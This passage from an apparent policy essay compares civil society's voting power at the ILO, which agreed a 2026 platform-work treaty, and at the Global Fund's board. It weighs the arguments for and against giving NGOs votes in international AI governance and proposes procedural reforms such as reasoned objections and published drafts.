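The workers' spokesperson helped to write the articles on automated management, which is more direct evidence of influence than any NGO could show in the AI Dialogue or at the summits. But not all the ideas came from the unions, as the World Employment Confederation noted in 2025 that the agreed language on algorithms resembled the EU's directive on platform work. Employers also used their votes to weaken the text. According to Human Rights Watch, most governments wanted stronger protections. Governments might therefore have written a tougher treaty alone, but they might never have started one without the unions.

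Other civil society groups had only a consultative role. Human Rights Watch sent comments throughout the drafting but had no vote, because the constitution provides only for "consultation" with other international NGOs. Sangam Tripathy, writing in Labour Review, complains that Article 24 favours mainstream unions over groups that app workers have formed themselves, because it requires governments to consult the "most representative" workers' organisations when they carry out the treaty. He has an interest here, since he advises a federation of such groups in India. Other articles mention organisations of platform workers, for example when a government wants to exempt some platforms, but the larger unions' role is more secure.

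The process was also slow. Delegates ran out of time for the Recommendation, which would have given governments detailed guidance, and Labour Review expects it to take another two or three years.

### The Global Fund's board

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid for treatment and prevention in poorer countries since 2002. Its board has 20 voting members in two blocs:

- **Recipients:** seven seats for groups of developing countries, one for NGOs from developing countries, one for NGOs from developed countries, and one for communities living with the diseases.
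- **Donors:** eight seats for donor governments, one for companies and one for private foundations.

The board tries to decide by consensus. If it votes, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present in each bloc, or seven of ten when everyone attends. The three civil society members share a bloc with seven developing-country members, so they can block a proposal if one of those seven joins them, but not on their own. This gives them bargaining power, while donors can still protect their money. Authoritarian governments accept the arrangement, including Rwanda, which shares one of the African seats.

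Governments give up less when a board votes on grants than when it votes on rules. A health minister who loses an argument on the board may receive less money or have to spend it differently, but her country's laws stay the same. The Fund also needs NGOs to reach people who avoid state clinics, such as drug users or gay men in countries that criminalise them. This fits Tallberg and colleagues' finding that international bodies are more open when governments need outsiders' help.

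An international fund for AI training and computing power would be a more promising place for civil society to ask for a vote than negotiations on limiting police use of facial recognition, where governments have less to gain from giving NGOs a vote. Many governments want the fund's money, and NGOs could help show whether it reached the intended users.

### The case for a vote on AI

A vote would let people affected by AI defend their own interests. If a government buys a welfare algorithm that wrongly flags a woman for fraud, she can't rely on that government to speak for her. The platform treaty supports this argument, because unions pressed for protection against automated suspensions that had cost their members income. So does the Global Fund, where people living with a disease help decide how to spend its money.

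Expertise is a weaker argument for giving non-governmental members a vote. Governments can learn what a researcher knows by letting her read the drafts and speak, and the ILO's constitution allows technical experts to join committees "without power to vote". A vote adds bargaining power, which helps people defend their interests but has little to do with whether a technical claim is correct.

Supporters also want civil society to act as a check on states and companies. At the ILO, unions can file complaints against governments and oppose employers' amendments. But a government that controls its national union has little to fear from that union's vote. Employers also vote at the ILO, and AI companies would probably demand the same treatment. Governments that seated executives beside ministers at Bletchley Park might well agree. Civil society could then gain the right to vote and still end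 up with weaker rules, if companies used their votes as employers have at the ILO.

### The case against

The most difficult objection is about representation. Unions have members whom the ILO can count, at least roughly, and the Global Fund can define a constituency by disease. But AI affects nearly everyone, in different ways. A group worried about losing control of advanced systems might vote for close government monitoring of large data centres, while a privacy group might vote against it. Neither could claim to speak for civil society as a whole. Seats for narrower constituencies, such as workers under automated management or people who depend on welfare systems, would be easier to justify.

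Critics also fear that NGOs from wealthy countries would dominate, but that depends on how the seats are divided. At the International Labour Organization, a worker delegate from Malawi has the same vote as one from Germany, and the Global Fund keeps a separate seat for NGOs from developing countries. Neither arrangement gives small organisations the staff to read every draft, so without funding for preparation, better-funded groups would still have an advantage.

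Sovereign equality is a weaker objection than China's position implies. Each ILO member state has four votes, and no state has to ratify a Convention it dislikes. China's government voted for a treaty that unions had helped to write. Governments do give up some control, because even if they all agreed, they could not adopt a Convention if the worker and employer delegates all voted against it. The Global Fund departs further from equality between states, since more than a hundred countries share seven seats, but the Fund doesn't make laws for them.

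Powerful states might also leave. The United States left the ILO in 1977, complaining, among other things, that communist governments controlled their countries' worker and employer delegates, and returned in 1980. In 2026 it stayed and voted against the platform treaty, which it can decline to ratify. The risk is greater for AI because a few countries host most of the leading developers. But the United States has largely stayed away from the AI Dialogue, where NGOs have no vote, so denying them a vote does not guarantee that powerful states will take part.

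On balance, the case for giving non-governmental members a vote is good where a body distributes money or where the affected people are already organised. It is much weaker for a forum that writes general rules on AI, mainly because nobody has a convincing way to choose the voters. Governments would also have to agree to the change, and in forums that decide by consensus, a single government could block it.

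### Reasoned objections and majority override

Governments would have to concede less under reforms that leave the votes with them. The ILO already has a rule that could replace the single-state objection in the Global Mechanism. Under Article 16 of its constitution, any government may object to an item on the Conference's agenda, but it must state its grounds, which the ILO circulates to all members. The Conference can then keep the item by a two-thirds vote. China and Russia are ILO members, so they are familiar with the principle.

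If the Global Mechanism had this rule, Russia would have had to explain each of its 43 objections in writing, and the other states could have voted to admit the organisations anyway. Only eight states objected to any organisation in 2026, so many of the votes would probably have succeeded. To save time, states could vote on the undisputed names as a list and vote separately only on the disputed ones.

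The NGO Committee's vote on Algeria's complaint showed that a majority can exclude organisations as well as admit them. The override would therefore work best in a forum open to all states, and if it could be used only to admit organisations. The ILO's credentials rule gives more protection, because a delegate takes part unless two-thirds vote to refuse her. Applied to NGOs, it would protect almost every critic from exclusion, but also almost every government-organised NGO.

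The main obstacle is getting such a rule adopted, as Canada and Chile found when they proposed a majority vote for the Global Mechanism. A requirement to give specific reasons may be easier to win because states would keep the power to object, but it would be less useful, since a state can give the same vague reason for 43 objections.

### Published drafts and answers to submissions

The ILO publishes several reports before delegates start to negotiate. According to a presentation from its training centre, ITCILO, its staff send governments a questionnaire, summarise the replies, propose conclusions and later circulate a draft treaty. Anyone can therefore see changes in wording, such as "primarily" becoming "mainly", and ask who wanted them. The AI summits publish no comparable record of how their texts change.

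Negotiators who expect their texts to be published may do their real bargaining in private, as the ILO's spokespersons did even though they started from published drafts. But the public could still compare the result with those drafts, which is impossible when only the final version is published.

A duty to answer submissions would address the most common complaint about consultations, that nobody can tell what happened to a submission. The AI Dialogue receives too many submissions for individual replies, but its Co-Chairs could group them by proposal. For a ban on social scoring, for example, the Co-Chairs could report how many organisations asked for it, whether the Co-Chairs raised it with governments, and why it did or did not appear in the draft. A reply saying only that they had "taken note" would not meet the duty.

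Publishing drafts and grouping answers are the easiest of these reforms to introduce, because the Co-Chairs and the Swiss summit hosts could do both without changing the voting rules.
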